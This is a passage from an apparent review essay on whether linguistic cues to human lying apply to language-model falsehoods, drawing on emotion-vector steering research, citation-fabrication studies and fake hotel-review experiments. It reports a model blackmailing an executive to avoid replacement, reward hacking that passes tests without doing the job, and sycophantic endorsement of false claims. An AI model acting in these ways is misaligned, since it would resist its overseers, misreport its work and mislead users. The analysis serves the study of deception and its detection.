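After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful AI assistant. Much of this character's use of "I" is in polite formulas like "I'd be happy to help", which don't describe an experience. The psychological accounts link first-person pronouns to whether a person wants to take responsibility for an event, which isn't at issue in a polite formula.

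Training on human preferences is a likely source of the warm tone. In a common version of this method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward function r that predicts which answer people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

They then train the model to write answers with a high reward. Suppose a friendly opening raises an answer's reward by 1. The formula predicts that people will prefer the friendly version 73 percent of the time, and the model learns to write friendly openings.

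The reward depends on the prompt and the answer, so the truth matters only if it changes which answer people prefer. A model that sells used cars might write, "I'm happy to tell you that the gearbox is in perfect order." LIWC, the word-counting program, would score this sentence at about 8 percent first-person pronouns and 17 percent positive emotion words. If the inspection report lists a cracked gearbox, the sentence is a lie, but its scores are the same. Raters who can't see the report have no reason to prefer a less cheerful version.

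Developers also train models to be honest, which may make lies rarer. But this training doesn't make the remaining lies sound guilty, because nothing in it rewards a model for sounding guilty while it lies.

Sofroniew and colleagues note that researchers partly blame preference training for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after widespread complaints about flattery. But training after the prediction stage doesn't always make a model more cheerful. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it weakened internal signals for "enthusiastic" and "playful" and strengthened those for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy". When a user called the trained model basically perfect, it replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

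A detector that treats enthusiasm as a sign of a fake would therefore probably flag some chatbots, or some versions of the same chatbot, more often than others, even if they all lied equally often.

### Emotion representations inside models

Besides studying the tone of the text, researchers have looked inside models for something that could function like guilt or fear.

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words. For each one, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They recorded the model's internal vectors as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions:

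v(guilty) = mean over "guilty" stories − mean over all emotions

They also removed components that varied in emotionally neutral text. The result is an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's internal space associated with a particular emotion. Researchers can measure how strongly the model's internal states point in that direction, and can also add the vector to those states while the model writes, which they call steering.

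The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In a message from a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol and felt great, changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, increased the activity of the "terrified" vector.

Steering also changed behaviour. In a simulated company, an early version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 percent, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

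Other studies suggest that such representations are common. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found them in nine small models from five families, and steering worked in models from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) changed the emotional tone of text in several languages by intervening inside models. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering affects reasoning, safety and the behaviour of agents over several steps, and that a stronger emotion doesn't always have a stronger effect.

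None of these results shows that lying activates a guilt or fear vector. Sofroniew and colleagues studied three behaviours in detail: blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Blackmail need not involve deception, since the threat can be entirely truthful. Sycophancy and reward hacking are closer to deception, but neither fits the leakage account.

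The reward hacking tests gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. When one task required it to sum lists of numbers impossibly fast, it cheated in 30 percent of runs without steering and in every run with the "desperate" vector added. Sofroniew and colleagues saw no clear signs of desperation in the text of a run steered this way. Suppressing "calm" also made the model cheat every time, but the text then included outbursts in capital letters. So steering with an emotion vector can cause misconduct with or without visible emotion. These observations about the text come from reading example transcripts, though, and counting emotion words might reveal smaller differences.

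In tests of sycophancy, steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic. When one user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but with the "loving" vector added it endorsed the claim and called the ability a "profound gift". A falsehood that a model tells to please someone may therefore contain more positive words than an honest reply, whereas human lies are expected to contain more negative ones.

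Another set of vectors has the most direct link to deception. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another, such as an employee who is desperate after missing a promotion but discusses it calmly with a coworker. The resulting "deflection" vectors are active when the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express. When the researchers steered the model with the fear deflection vector, a character whom the prompt described as afraid of a creditor's death threat answered, "I'm not afraid of anything." The anger deflection vector was active while the model wrote its blackmail email in measured, professional language, and the ordinary "angry" vector was much less active.

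This representation of concealment tends to produce calm denials. Such denials could still raise the count of negative emotion words, since LIWC would count the "afraid" in "I'm not afraid". A researcher relying on that count might mistake a denial for leakage.

### The case for and against a counterpart of guilt or fear

A functional counterpart of guilt would be an internal state that lying triggers and that changes a model's behaviour roughly as guilt changes a person's. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether the model feels anything.

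The case in favour is that the model has many of the parts of the human mechanism. It has a "guilty" vector that makes words like "conscience" and "shame" more likely. When Sofroniew and colleagues added this vector to the model's reply to a simple greeting, the model produced a garbled confession about having disclosed information. Nervousness also seems to restrain the model. Without steering, its reasoning usually showed some moral concern even when it went on to blackmail. Suppressing the "nervous" vector removed much of that concern and led to more blackmail.

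That last result gives little support to the leakage account, even though it resembles human fear. Leakage requires the liar to be nervous while lying, but here the less nervous model behaved worse.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that these vectors fall short of functional emotion. In their view, having an emotion involves both interpreting a situation and reorganising one's processing in response. A frightened person's attention narrows, their decisions speed up and their body prepares to act. They accept that Claude interprets situations somewhat as people do, but argue that its emotion vectors affect the output like any other feature of the context, without reorganising its processing. They add that the same emotion produces variable patterns in human brains, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of a concept than like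 fear.

The objection about reorganisation is only partly convincing. Goldenberg and Gross point out that the amount of computation per token is fixed, but what a model attends to depends on its internal states, and steering changes those states. Attention might therefore still narrow, and researchers would have to measure whether it does.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether a program could identify the emotion in similar stories using static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to occur together. These vectors separated each emotion from eleven others with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Being able to read an emotion from a model's internal states is therefore weak evidence that those states contain anything beyond word associations. This objection doesn't apply to the steering results, which show that the emotion vectors inside a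 model affect what it does.

The biggest gap in the case for these deception cues is the lack of evidence that emotional states persist in a model. A nervous liar stays nervous through a whole story, including the parts unrelated to the lie. The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so in a cheerful sentence about a gearbox they would probably track cheer. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to find a lasting hidden emotion. It identified the hidden emotion in 76 percent of test dialogues, against about 7 percent for guessing, but on ordinary documents it responded mostly to passages with little emotional content. They think a model might instead store such a state in a form their method misses, or retrieve it from earlier text when needed.

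So a model could have something that works like guilt in some respects and still show no guilt in its lies. Measuring the "guilty" and "afraid" vectors during strategic lies and matching true statements would address the question much more directly than counting emotion words.

### "I" and family as signs of a human author

First-person pronouns also affect what readers believe about a text. *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) describes six experiments in which 4,600 participants read short personal profiles and judged whether a person or an AI system had written each one. Half the profiles came from real users of Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru. The rest came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, further trained on profiles from the same sites.

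Participants were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Neither bonus payments for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped. Yet participants agreed with one another more often than chance would predict, which suggests that they used the same mistaken rules.

Many readers said that details about family and life experiences, or the use of "I", made a profile seem human. Jakesch and colleagues checked these rules with odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that a feature makes an AI author less likely. The first column of numbers shows how each feature affected readers' suspicions, and the second shows how it related to the real author.

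| Feature of the profile | Readers suspected AI | AI had written it |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |

Pronouns and family words influenced readers but were unrelated to who had written the profile. Repetition was a useful clue that readers gave too little weight.

A language model can produce the features that readers trust. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which profiles people would judge to be human-written, then used the classifiers to select from a large number of new machine-written profiles. Readers judged 65.7 percent of the selected profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7 percent of the profiles that people had written.

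These experiments tested beliefs about authorship, not lying. The two are connected in personal profiles because a model that writes "I love hosting with my husband" makes an inherently false claim, and the same words make the profile seem human. The selected profiles would probably also look honest under the self-distancing account if they contained more "I".

The accuracy figures come from a working paper on models that are now very old, and later results vary with the kind of text. In *A moral Turing test*, readers could weakly detect moral justifications written by language models, and length, typos and first-person usage affected how well they did. In the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people used "I" and "my" more than GPT-4 did, so these words could have served as modest evidence that an opponent was human. Instructing GPT-4 to argue from personal experience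 might remove that difference.

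## Sensory detail and checkable facts

Missing memory is the last of the four proposed causes. Psychologists also use the theory behind it, reality monitoring, to score statements. Coders look for the kind of detail that a real memory should supply. In another method, the verifiability approach, they look for details that someone else could check, on the assumption that liars avoid them.

### What coders count

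Johnson and Raye reasoned that people take in real events through the senses but build imagined ones by thinking. The traces this thinking leaves in an account are called cognitive operations. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night." The speaker is inferring from the weather that they wore a coat, and may not remember wearing it.

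To score a statement for reality monitoring, a coder counts its sensory, spatial and temporal details and treats cognitive operations as a sign of invention. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which truth-tellers scored higher than liars (d = 0.55, or an AUC of about 0.65). Each individual criterion had a smaller effect than the total score, from d = 0.25 for spatial details to 0.51 for temporal details. *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* cites earlier reviews in which the method was 63 to 82 percent accurate. In *Detecting Deception through Linguistic Cues*, however, classifiers could not separate true from false accounts using the reality monitoring criteria alone, though they could with automatically extracted language features (77.3 percent accuracy).

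German psychologists developed criteria-based content analysis, which is similar to reality monitoring, to assess children's testimony in sexual abuse trials. Its 19 criteria include the amount of detail, unexpected complications, and corrections that a witness makes without prompting. It distinguishes adults' lies from truths about as well as reality monitoring does (d = 0.55), and children's somewhat better (d = 0.78).

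Vrij and colleagues doubt that missing memories fully explain these results. Many liars tell a mostly true story with one false part, so they have memories to draw on, but they still give fewer details. In one experiment, participants went on a mission, and the liars had to lie only about why they went. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so the liars could have told the whole truth, but they reported less than the truth-tellers. Vrij and colleagues think liars are often unwilling to give details because a simple story is easier to repeat and gives an investigator fewer leads.

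Deceptive stories that are mostly true are also hard to distinguish from truthful ones by their wording. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) found that only a few theory-based features indicated deception, often weakly. Words like "remember" and "forget" were slightly more common in the deceptive stories (d = 0.17).

### A hotel room nobody stayed in

Suppose a chatbot writes this in a hotel review: "When we got in on Friday evening, the room smelled of lemon, the carpet was soft under our feet, and we could hear a piano from the bar below, so it must have been the hotel's jazz night." The table shows how a coder would treat each part and whether anyone could check it.

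| Words | Reality monitoring | Could someone check? |
|---|---|---|
| "on Friday evening" | Credit for time | Yes, in the booking records |
| "smelled of lemon" | Credit for smell | No |
| "soft under our feet" | Credit for touch | Only by visiting the room |
| "hear a piano" | Credit for sound | Hardly |
| "from the bar below" | Credit for place | Yes, on a floor plan |
| "so it must have been the hotel's jazz night" | Counts against, as reasoning | Yes, in the events calendar |

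The sentence scores five points for truthfulness and one against, even though the stay it describes never happened. The part that counts against it is also among the easiest to look up.

A language model that describes a couple smelling lemon and hearing a piano on a Friday has no lived experience of the scene, whether or not the description is accurate. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, which compares human confabulation with errors by language models, points out that models lack episodic memory, the memory of particular events. The model could have written the same words in the same way if the scene had really happened. Reality monitoring relies on a difference between accounts that come from perception and accounts that come from imagination, but a model's true and false accounts both come from the same source.

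Vivid detail is also easy for a model to produce. Adding that a hotel room smelled "of lemon" takes only a few more tokens, each requiring the usual fixed amount of computation, and the model's training text contains many descriptions of hotel rooms to imitate. A human liar may leave out the smell because they can't think of one or want to keep the story simple. The first reason hardly applies to a model trained on thousands of reviews, and an instruction to write vividly would probably overcome the second.

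A model sometimes has a record of a real event, because some chatbots store facts about their users and a guest can paste notes into the prompt. A true review would then have a source that an invented one lacks, but that source also limits what the model can honestly write. If the notes mention only a late check-in, a broken lamp and a good breakfast, a faithful review can include only those details, while an invented one can add sights, sounds and smells. The truthful review could easily score lower for detail.

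The score may therefore depend more on the model's habits and instructions than on whether the statement is true. Pfründer and colleagues computed the score as perceptual words minus words about thinking. In their rewriting experiment, a language model raised it whether it rewrote a statement to look truthful or to look deceptive.

### Details that could give a liar away

The verifiability approach is based on a dilemma that liars face. People tend to believe detailed accounts, so a liar has a reason to add details, but an investigator can check some of them. It is safest to add only details that nobody can check. For example, "I was reading at home alone" is safer than "I was at the library with Maria Lopez, and I borrowed two books," because the second version names a witness and the library should have a record of the loan.

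Vrij and colleagues count a detail as checkable if it describes an activity that a person carried out with or in front of a named person, that a camera recorded, or that left a digital or physical trace, such as a phone call or a receipt. They cite a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which liars gave fewer checkable details than truth-tellers. The effect was 0.42 on a scale nearly the same as d. It rose to 0.80 when interviewers asked for checkable details, because truth-tellers responded to the request more than liars did. These effects correspond to AUCs of about 0.62 and 0.71. Vrij and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that most of this research comes from a few laboratories.

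*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* discusses a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons, which found that truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars, but liars did not give more uncheckable ones. The second result conflicts with *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, which describes liars as inflating their accounts with uncheckable details, so that a plain count of details makes them look more honest.

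In the verifiability approach, a coder counts the details in a statement that someone could check, but doesn't have to check them. The count is informative about people because the fear of being checked affects which details a liar will include. A chatbot isn't necessarily constrained in this way. It can write "we had dinner with Dana Ortiz at 7 p.m. on 14 March and paid by card" when no dinner took place and Dana Ortiz may not exist. A coder would still count the named witness and the payment record as evidence that the statement is true.

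Checking the card company's records for the payment would expose the claim as false, whether or not the writer was nervous, remembered the dinner or was a person. This check is therefore the step that still works on a model, even though the coder can skip it with people.

Comparing statements with evidence also works well for detecting human lies. In a technique called Strategic Use of Evidence, the interviewer reveals evidence gradually. For example, an interviewer who has camera footage of a suspect collecting a package at a station might first say only that the police know about a visit to the station. A meta-analysis of eight studies found that truth-tellers' statements fitted the evidence much better than liars' statements did, with a d of 1.06, or an AUC of about 0.77. Vrij and colleagues caution that researchers design these experiments so that the interviewer has useful evidence,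 which real investigators often lack, and that this may partly explain the large effect.

### What a check can establish

Some statements are much easier to check than others. *FactBench* (2024), a test of language models' factual accuracy, distinguishes statements that a fact-checker can compare directly with a source from those that need further context. For example, a fact-checker can directly check a claim about the memory bandwidth of a particular graphics card. The same is true of "The bar is on the ground floor" once the reader knows which hotel it is, but checking "we had a room above the bar" also requires the guest's name and a record of the booking.

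A false review can therefore pass many checks. A chatbot with the hotel's website in its prompt may describe the bar, the carpet and the jazz night correctly while falsely claiming to have stayed there. To catch the lie, someone has to check whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel, as Hotels.com does by requiring a booking.

A check also can't show whether a false statement is a strategic lie or a hallucination. If a model tells a buyer that a garage replaced a car's gearbox in May, and the garage has no record of the work, the buyer learns only that the claim is unreliable.

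### Invented references

Scholarly references consist almost entirely of checkable details: authors, year, title, journal, and usually a DOI, which identifies a particular article. Someone bluffing in an essay would be safer writing "research has shown", but language models often make up a full reference.

PsyPost's *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors* reports that researchers checked 176 references in six reviews written by a model, searching for each one in databases such as Google Scholar, Scopus and PubMed. Of the cited works, 35 did not exist. The other 141 did, but almost half of those references had at least one error, such as a wrong DOI. By these figures, more than half but less than 60 percent of the references were faulty, so the headline is a little high.

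An earlier study of ChatGPT found that between 6 and 60 percent of its references were false, depending on the field of psychology. Dolan (2024), in *ChatGPT hallucinates fake but plausible scientific citations at a staggering rate*, reports that the invented ones included real researchers' names and correctly formatted DOIs. The rates are too old to reveal much about current models, especially those that search the web before they answer. But an invented reference will still have a name, a year and a journal, because nearly all references in a model's training text do.

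Scoring these references by their number of checkable details would rate a non-existent article as highly as a real one. Following the DOI takes a minute and usually shows whether the article exists. A court case or the date of a speech can be looked up just as easily, and fact-checkers treat claims in news stories in much the same way.

Invented references are arguably not a test of the verifiability approach, because the theory is about liars who know the truth and fear exposure, and a hallucinating model is not trying to hide anything. Strategic lies might be different. A model that plans its lie in a reasoning trace could work out that naming a garage the buyer could call is risky, or it could pick up vagueness from the human liars in its training text. Researchers could test this by having a model sell the same faulty car to two buyers, one of whom mentions that they will call the garage.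 If the theory applies, the model's lies to that buyer should contain fewer checkable details than its lies to the other, while its true statements should contain at least as many.

### Few studies have scored machine-written accounts

Very little published research scores machine-written testimony or life stories with reality monitoring, criteria-based content analysis or the verifiability approach. The closest studies each lack part of what such a test would need.

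*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) fact-checks a gift book of 366 daily first-person entries, 198,949 words in all, that a professional author drafted about her own life with a chatbot. According to the project's documentation, the chatbot's inputs were a template and a quotation for each day, so it had no record of her life to draw on. The author then asked what fraction of the book's "memories" would match an independent record of events when compared scene by scene, which she could not have learned by counting the smells and sounds in the entries. As the subject of the book, she knows the events unusually well, but the audit rests on one interested person's judgement.

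*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a police interview. The researchers showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery and had them write a witness statement 15 minutes later with help from GPT. Half the conditions used an ordinary chatbot, and the other half used one that followed a standard eyewitness protocol. An hour later, participants answered questions about the facts, their impressions of the event and their trust in GPT. The study examined witnesses' recall and beliefs, and it had no group that wrote without GPT. Its statements would also be hard to analyze with reality monitoring, because some users asked the chatbot for details they might have missed, so a single sentence could combine what a person saw with what a model suggested.

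The closest evidence on sensory language comes from fiction. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) analysed the settings in 8,000 machine-written stories and found them more atmospheric than those in human fiction, with less action and less sense of a body moving through a place. Atmosphere may well count as sensory detail. However, both the people and the models were making things up, so the difference is an effect of authorship and is not evidence about lying.

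A better comparison could draw on Hippocorpus, the collection of personal stories that Pfründer and colleagues used to train their classifier. Online workers first wrote 2,779 stories about recent events in their own lives and summarised each in a few sentences (*Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, 2022). Other workers received the summaries and wrote 2,756 stories as if the events had happened to them, which put them in much the same position as a model given a prompt.

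Researchers could give a model the same summaries, but every first-person story it wrote would be false. To vary the truth while keeping the author constant, they would also need to give the model the original writer's full account and have it report that account faithfully. The faithful report and the story written from the summary would both have to be in the third person and the same length. Even then, a higher score for the faithful report might only mean that the model had copied the original writer's sensory details.

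## Hotel reviews by honest guests, lying people and ChatGPT

Hotel reviews allowed an early comparison of machine-written falsehoods with human lies. Ott and colleagues had already published 400 reviews by guests of 20 Chicago hotels and 400 by people they paid to invent a stay there. Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023) had ChatGPT write 400 more and compared the three groups on four features of the text. Their paper, *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, appeared in the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology* in 2024.

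### Four cues in 1,200 reviews

Two of the features are simple shares of the words in a review: emotion words, and adjectives, which indicate how descriptive the text is. Analytic style is a LIWC score out of 100 that rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, auxiliary verbs, adverbs, conjunctions and negations. "The view of the river from the bar" would score high, and "we were so happy that we didn't leave" would score low. Reading ease falls as sentences and words get longer:

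reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The means below come from *Paper Reading* (2023), a blog post whose author reran the analysis on the study's public data. The output also gives the spread within the groups, which for emotion words is about 3 percentage points. The standardised difference between ChatGPT and the honest guests is therefore

d = (12.14 − 7.28) / 3.00 = 1.62.

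A positive d in the table means that the false reviews scored higher than the guests' reviews.

| Cue | ChatGPT | Lying people | Honest guests | d, lying people and guests | d, ChatGPT and guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion words (% of words) | 12.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 0.13 | 1.62 |
| Adjectives (% of words) | 11.6 | 8.1 | 9.1 | −0.33 | 0.79 |
| Analytic style | 71.1 | 61.5 | 69.4 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
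| Reading ease | 55.2 | 66.6 | 69.5 | −0.29 | −1.44 |

Reading ease is the only cue that clearly changes in the same direction in human and machine falsehoods. The hired writers' reviews were slightly harder to read than the guests', and ChatGPT's were much harder. ChatGPT's 14-point drop in reading ease would require about 17 extra syllables per 100 words if sentence length stayed the same. Neither result fits the mental-effort account, which predicts that lies will be simpler.

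Both kinds of false review also contain more emotion words than the honest ones, but the hired writers' increase is so small that it could be chance (p = 0.06). ChatGPT's increase is twelve times as large. How favourable the reviews were is unlikely to explain it, since the guests had given five stars and both the hired writers and ChatGPT were told to write praise.

The other two cues don't carry over to ChatGPT. Hired writers who invented a stay used fewer adjectives than real guests and scored lower on analytic style, as one would expect from the many verbs and pronouns that Ott and colleagues found in their stories. ChatGPT used more adjectives than the guests, and the small difference between its analytic score and theirs could be chance (p = 0.20).

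Markowitz and colleagues report that machine text was more analytic, emotional and descriptive than human text, and less readable. But in the rerun, ChatGPT scored almost 10 points higher than the lying people on analytic style and less than 2 points higher than the honest guests, so the difference in analytic style is mostly between ChatGPT and the lying people.

The values of d are approximate because they use a single standard deviation for all three groups. Other evidence suggests that ChatGPT's reviews vary less than people's. If so, that standard deviation is too small for comparing honest guests with lying people, and the differences between those two groups are even smaller than the d values indicate.

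### Thirteen estimated traits

Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *I Slept Like a Baby*, compared the same human reviews with 400 new ones from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They asked it each time for a positive review of 120 words. The title refers to a review in which ChatGPT claimed to have "slept like a baby every night".

For each review, the researchers estimated 13 traits of the supposed writer: age, gender, empathy, five personality traits such as openness and extraversion, and five "behavioural" dimensions, which are patterns of word use that earlier researchers extracted from Facebook posts. The estimates came from statistical models that link people's social media posts to what they reported about themselves. When the models were tested on new people, their estimates correlated at 0.86 with real age, but only at 0.35 to 0.43 with the personality traits and at 0.26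 with empathy. A review's empathy score is therefore better understood as a summary of its vocabulary than as a measure of anyone's empathy.

Giorgi and colleagues then trained classifiers to separate each pair of groups, using either the 13 traits or other inputs. The table gives the AUCs.

| Input to the classifier | Lying people and guests | ChatGPT and lying people | ChatGPT and guests |
|---|---|---|---|
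| 13 estimated traits | 0.678 | 0.925 | 0.966 |
| Number of words and average word length | 0.585 | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| LIWC categories | 0.815 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Words and short phrases | 0.826 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Whatever the input, classifiers distinguished ChatGPT from people better than they distinguished lying people from honest ones. In the second row, a classifier given only the number and length of the words in a review separated ChatGPT from the guests slightly better than one given all 13 traits, which fits poorly with a psychological interpretation. Longer words probably account for much of this difference between ChatGPT and the guests, given how hard ChatGPT's reviews were to read in the study by Markowitz and colleagues.

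Giorgi and colleagues also measured how far apart the groups were on each trait, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This measure compares the shares of two groups that fall below each score and takes the largest gap, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For openness, the distance was 0.44 between ChatGPT and the guests, 0.34 between ChatGPT and the lying people, and 0.11 between the two groups of people.

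They write that ChatGPT was nearer to the liars than to the honest guests on 11 of the 13 traits, and suggest that deceptive text may differ from truthful text whether a person or a model wrote it. Their tables show ChatGPT nearer to the liars on 9 of the 13, sometimes by a tiny margin. For agreeableness, its distance was 0.235 from the liars and 0.238 from the guests. On one of the behavioural dimensions, ChatGPT was much nearer to the guests.

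Some of ChatGPT's resemblance to the hired writers may have a simpler explanation. Both were asked to write a positive review of a hotel that someone else had chosen, whereas the guests decided for themselves to write about a place they had stayed in. An honest text commissioned in the same way might show the same resemblance.

### Why the three groups can't isolate the effect of lying

Neither study includes a fourth group, truthful text written by ChatGPT. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of authorship from the effect of truthfulness.

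Suppose honest guests' reviews average b on some cue. Let A be the authorship effect, V the veracity effect in people and W the veracity effect in the model.

| | True text | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | b (honest guests) | b + V (lying people) |
| Written by a model | b + A (missing) | b + A + W (ChatGPT) |

For emotion words, the difference between ChatGPT and the guests gives

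A + W = 12.14 − 7.28 = 4.86.

This is one equation with two unknowns. ChatGPT may always write with that much emotion, in which case A is 4.86 and W is 0. Falsehood could instead account for the whole gap, so that A is 0 and W is 4.86. It's also possible that ChatGPT's true texts are more emotional than its false ones, for example with A at 6 and W at −1.14. All three possibilities fit the data equally well. A million more false reviews would make the total more precise but wouldn't show how much of it comes from A and how much from W.

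The hired writers' reviews don't supply the missing number either. They differ from the guests' reviews by V = 0.40. If falsehood affected models exactly as it affects people, W would also be 0.40 and A would be 4.46, but the comparison was meant to test whether it does. V also isn't a clean estimate of how falsehood affects people, because the hired writers and the guests were different people with different reasons to write.

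The design does support Markowitz and colleagues' narrower claim that ChatGPT's reviews differ in language from reviews by people who set out to deceive. Both groups of reviews are false, so the missing group doesn't affect this comparison, and the reviews differ clearly on all four cues. Machine falsehoods therefore don't read like human lies, at least in this genre and for this model, but the comparison doesn't show why.

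### Whether a machine-written review is false by nature

Markowitz and colleagues answer the complaint about the missing group by arguing that machine text is "inherently deceptive" when it communicates the kind of personal experience that only people have. ChatGPT has never slept in a hotel, so on this view it cannot write a truthful first-person review.

The published title calls the machine reviews "inherently false", which is safer because it doesn't imply an intention. With that wording, the argument is right about reviews that claim a stay. It is also useful to a booking site that wants to remove reviews of invented stays. If a classifier can show that a model made up the whole review, the site can conclude that the stay is fictional without knowing why ChatGPT's reviews sound as they do.

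If every review by ChatGPT is false, falsehood can't explain why one has more emotion words than another, which makes the reviews less informative about cues to deception. To learn whether a cue depends on falsehood, researchers also need accurate text by the model, such as a summary of a hotel's real facilities.

ChatGPT can turn a guest's notes on a real stay into a review, which she then posts under her own name. A classifier that relies on ChatGPT's writing patterns would probably flag that review, so the practical argument also weakens once honest guests use chatbots to write.

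Stony Brook University's *Can you tell which of these two reviews was written* quotes Nikita Soni, who worked on the study by Giorgi and colleagues. She gives a different argument, that ChatGPT's reviews are inherently deceptive because the reviews it learned from may or may not be true. This is less convincing, because a model trained only on honest guests' reviews would still be describing a stay it never had, and one trained on many fake reviews could still describe the hotel's location correctly.

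Much of the gap seems to come from who wrote the text, not whether it is false. Markowitz and colleagues ran the same comparison on 900 news headlines, some by people and some by ChatGPT, and found the same four differences. A headline doesn't claim that its writer stayed at a hotel, so the argument about personal experience doesn't apply to it. ChatGPT's ordinary style is the better explanation, unless its headlines happened to be false for other reasons.

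The other result is in the appendix of the study by Giorgi and colleagues. For their main set of reviews, they had changed two settings so that ChatGPT would avoid repeating words. With the default settings and the same prompt, ChatGPT's reviews were further from the guests' on 10 of the 13 traits. For openness, the distance rose from 0.44 to 0.55. Both sets describe stays that never happened, so falsehood can't explain the change.

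### GPT-4, other languages and later work

The sizes of these gaps apply to the ChatGPT of 2023, and models have changed a great deal since then. When Giorgi and colleagues tested the next model, GPT-4, its writing was closer to human writing than GPT-3.5's had been. On several traits, it differed from the honest guests' writing about as little as the lying people's did.

Some of that improvement may come from the prompt. GPT-4 was asked for 20 reviews at once in the chat window and wrote short ones, averaging 63 words. A fairer comparison is with GPT-3.5 under the same prompt, which produced reviews averaging 53 words. In that comparison, GPT-4 was closer to the guests than GPT-3.5 on 9 of the 13 traits. The distance from the guests fell from 0.66 to 0.19 on empathy, but grew from 0.35 to 0.50 on one of the behavioural dimensions.

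In *MAiDE-up*, Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024) used GPT-4 on a larger scale. They collected 10,000 reviews from Booking.com in ten languages, half positive and half negative, and had GPT-4 write 10,000 fake ones with the same mix of languages, cities and opinions. The prompt told the model that it was a well-travelled tourist reviewing hotels it had stayed in, and included real reviews as examples.

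The fakes contained more adjectives in eight of the ten languages. In German, real guests used more, and in Korean there was no clear difference. The fakes were also harder to read in six of the seven languages that the researchers could score, with German again the exception. Of the four languages scored for analytic style, only English showed a reliable difference. A cue that reverses between English and German is unlikely to be a general sign of falsehood, though the reversal could easily be a quirk of how one model writes German.

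Even in English, the effect sizes differ from the Chicago results. Dividing the reported gaps by the average spread gives a d of about 0.25 for adjectives and −0.49 for reading ease, compared with 0.79 and −1.44 in Chicago. The effect for analytic style is larger, at about 1.1 compared with 0.09 in Chicago. The model, the prompt and the guests all changed between the studies. Booking.com asks for good and bad points in separate boxes, which invites short notes, while the Chicago guests had written longer reviews on TripAdvisor. The differences between machine and human reviews therefore also depend on which human reviews are used.

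GPT-4's English reviews shared one feature of vocabulary with human lies. They mentioned city names such as "Bucharest" and "Washington" more often than real reviews did, much as "Chicago" was a sign of an invented review in the data from Ott and colleagues. Real guests wrote more about cleaning and time. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes an attempt to have a language model explain why certain words mark the Chicago fakes. The model's explanation was that deceptive writers rely on prominent place and brand names and overemphasise luxury.

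The hired writers and GPT-4 may both have relied on the hotel's name and city because the task supplied those details and neither had a stay to draw on. Of all the similarities in these studies, this one seems the most likely to have a shared cause, since a lack of memories could produce it in both a person and a model. However, an accurate description of a hotel's location would also name the city, and without true text by GPT-4 for comparison, we again can't tell which explanation is right.

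Ignat and colleagues also measured how well people and classifiers could spot the fakes. Native speakers classified 71.5 percent of 200 reviews correctly and tended to suspect complex, formal ones. A language model trained on 16,000 of the reviews reached 94.8 percent accuracy, but only 76.6 percent when trained on 200. Classifiers using only the score for analytic style, adjectives or reading ease were 53 to 61 percent accurate. Some of those scores were unavailable in several languages, which lowered the results, but the style cues that attract most of the psychological interpretation were still much less useful than the words themselves.

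Readers and models without such training do worse. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, a 2025 study of machine-written product reviews, describes them in its subtitle as indistinguishable to humans and machines. It reports that people tended to be sceptical, so a polished real review could look fake to them, while a slightly flawed fake with a neutral tone passed as real. xAI's model Grok-3 consistently classified reviews as real. People and models also agreed little about which reviews were fake, which suggests they relied on different cues.

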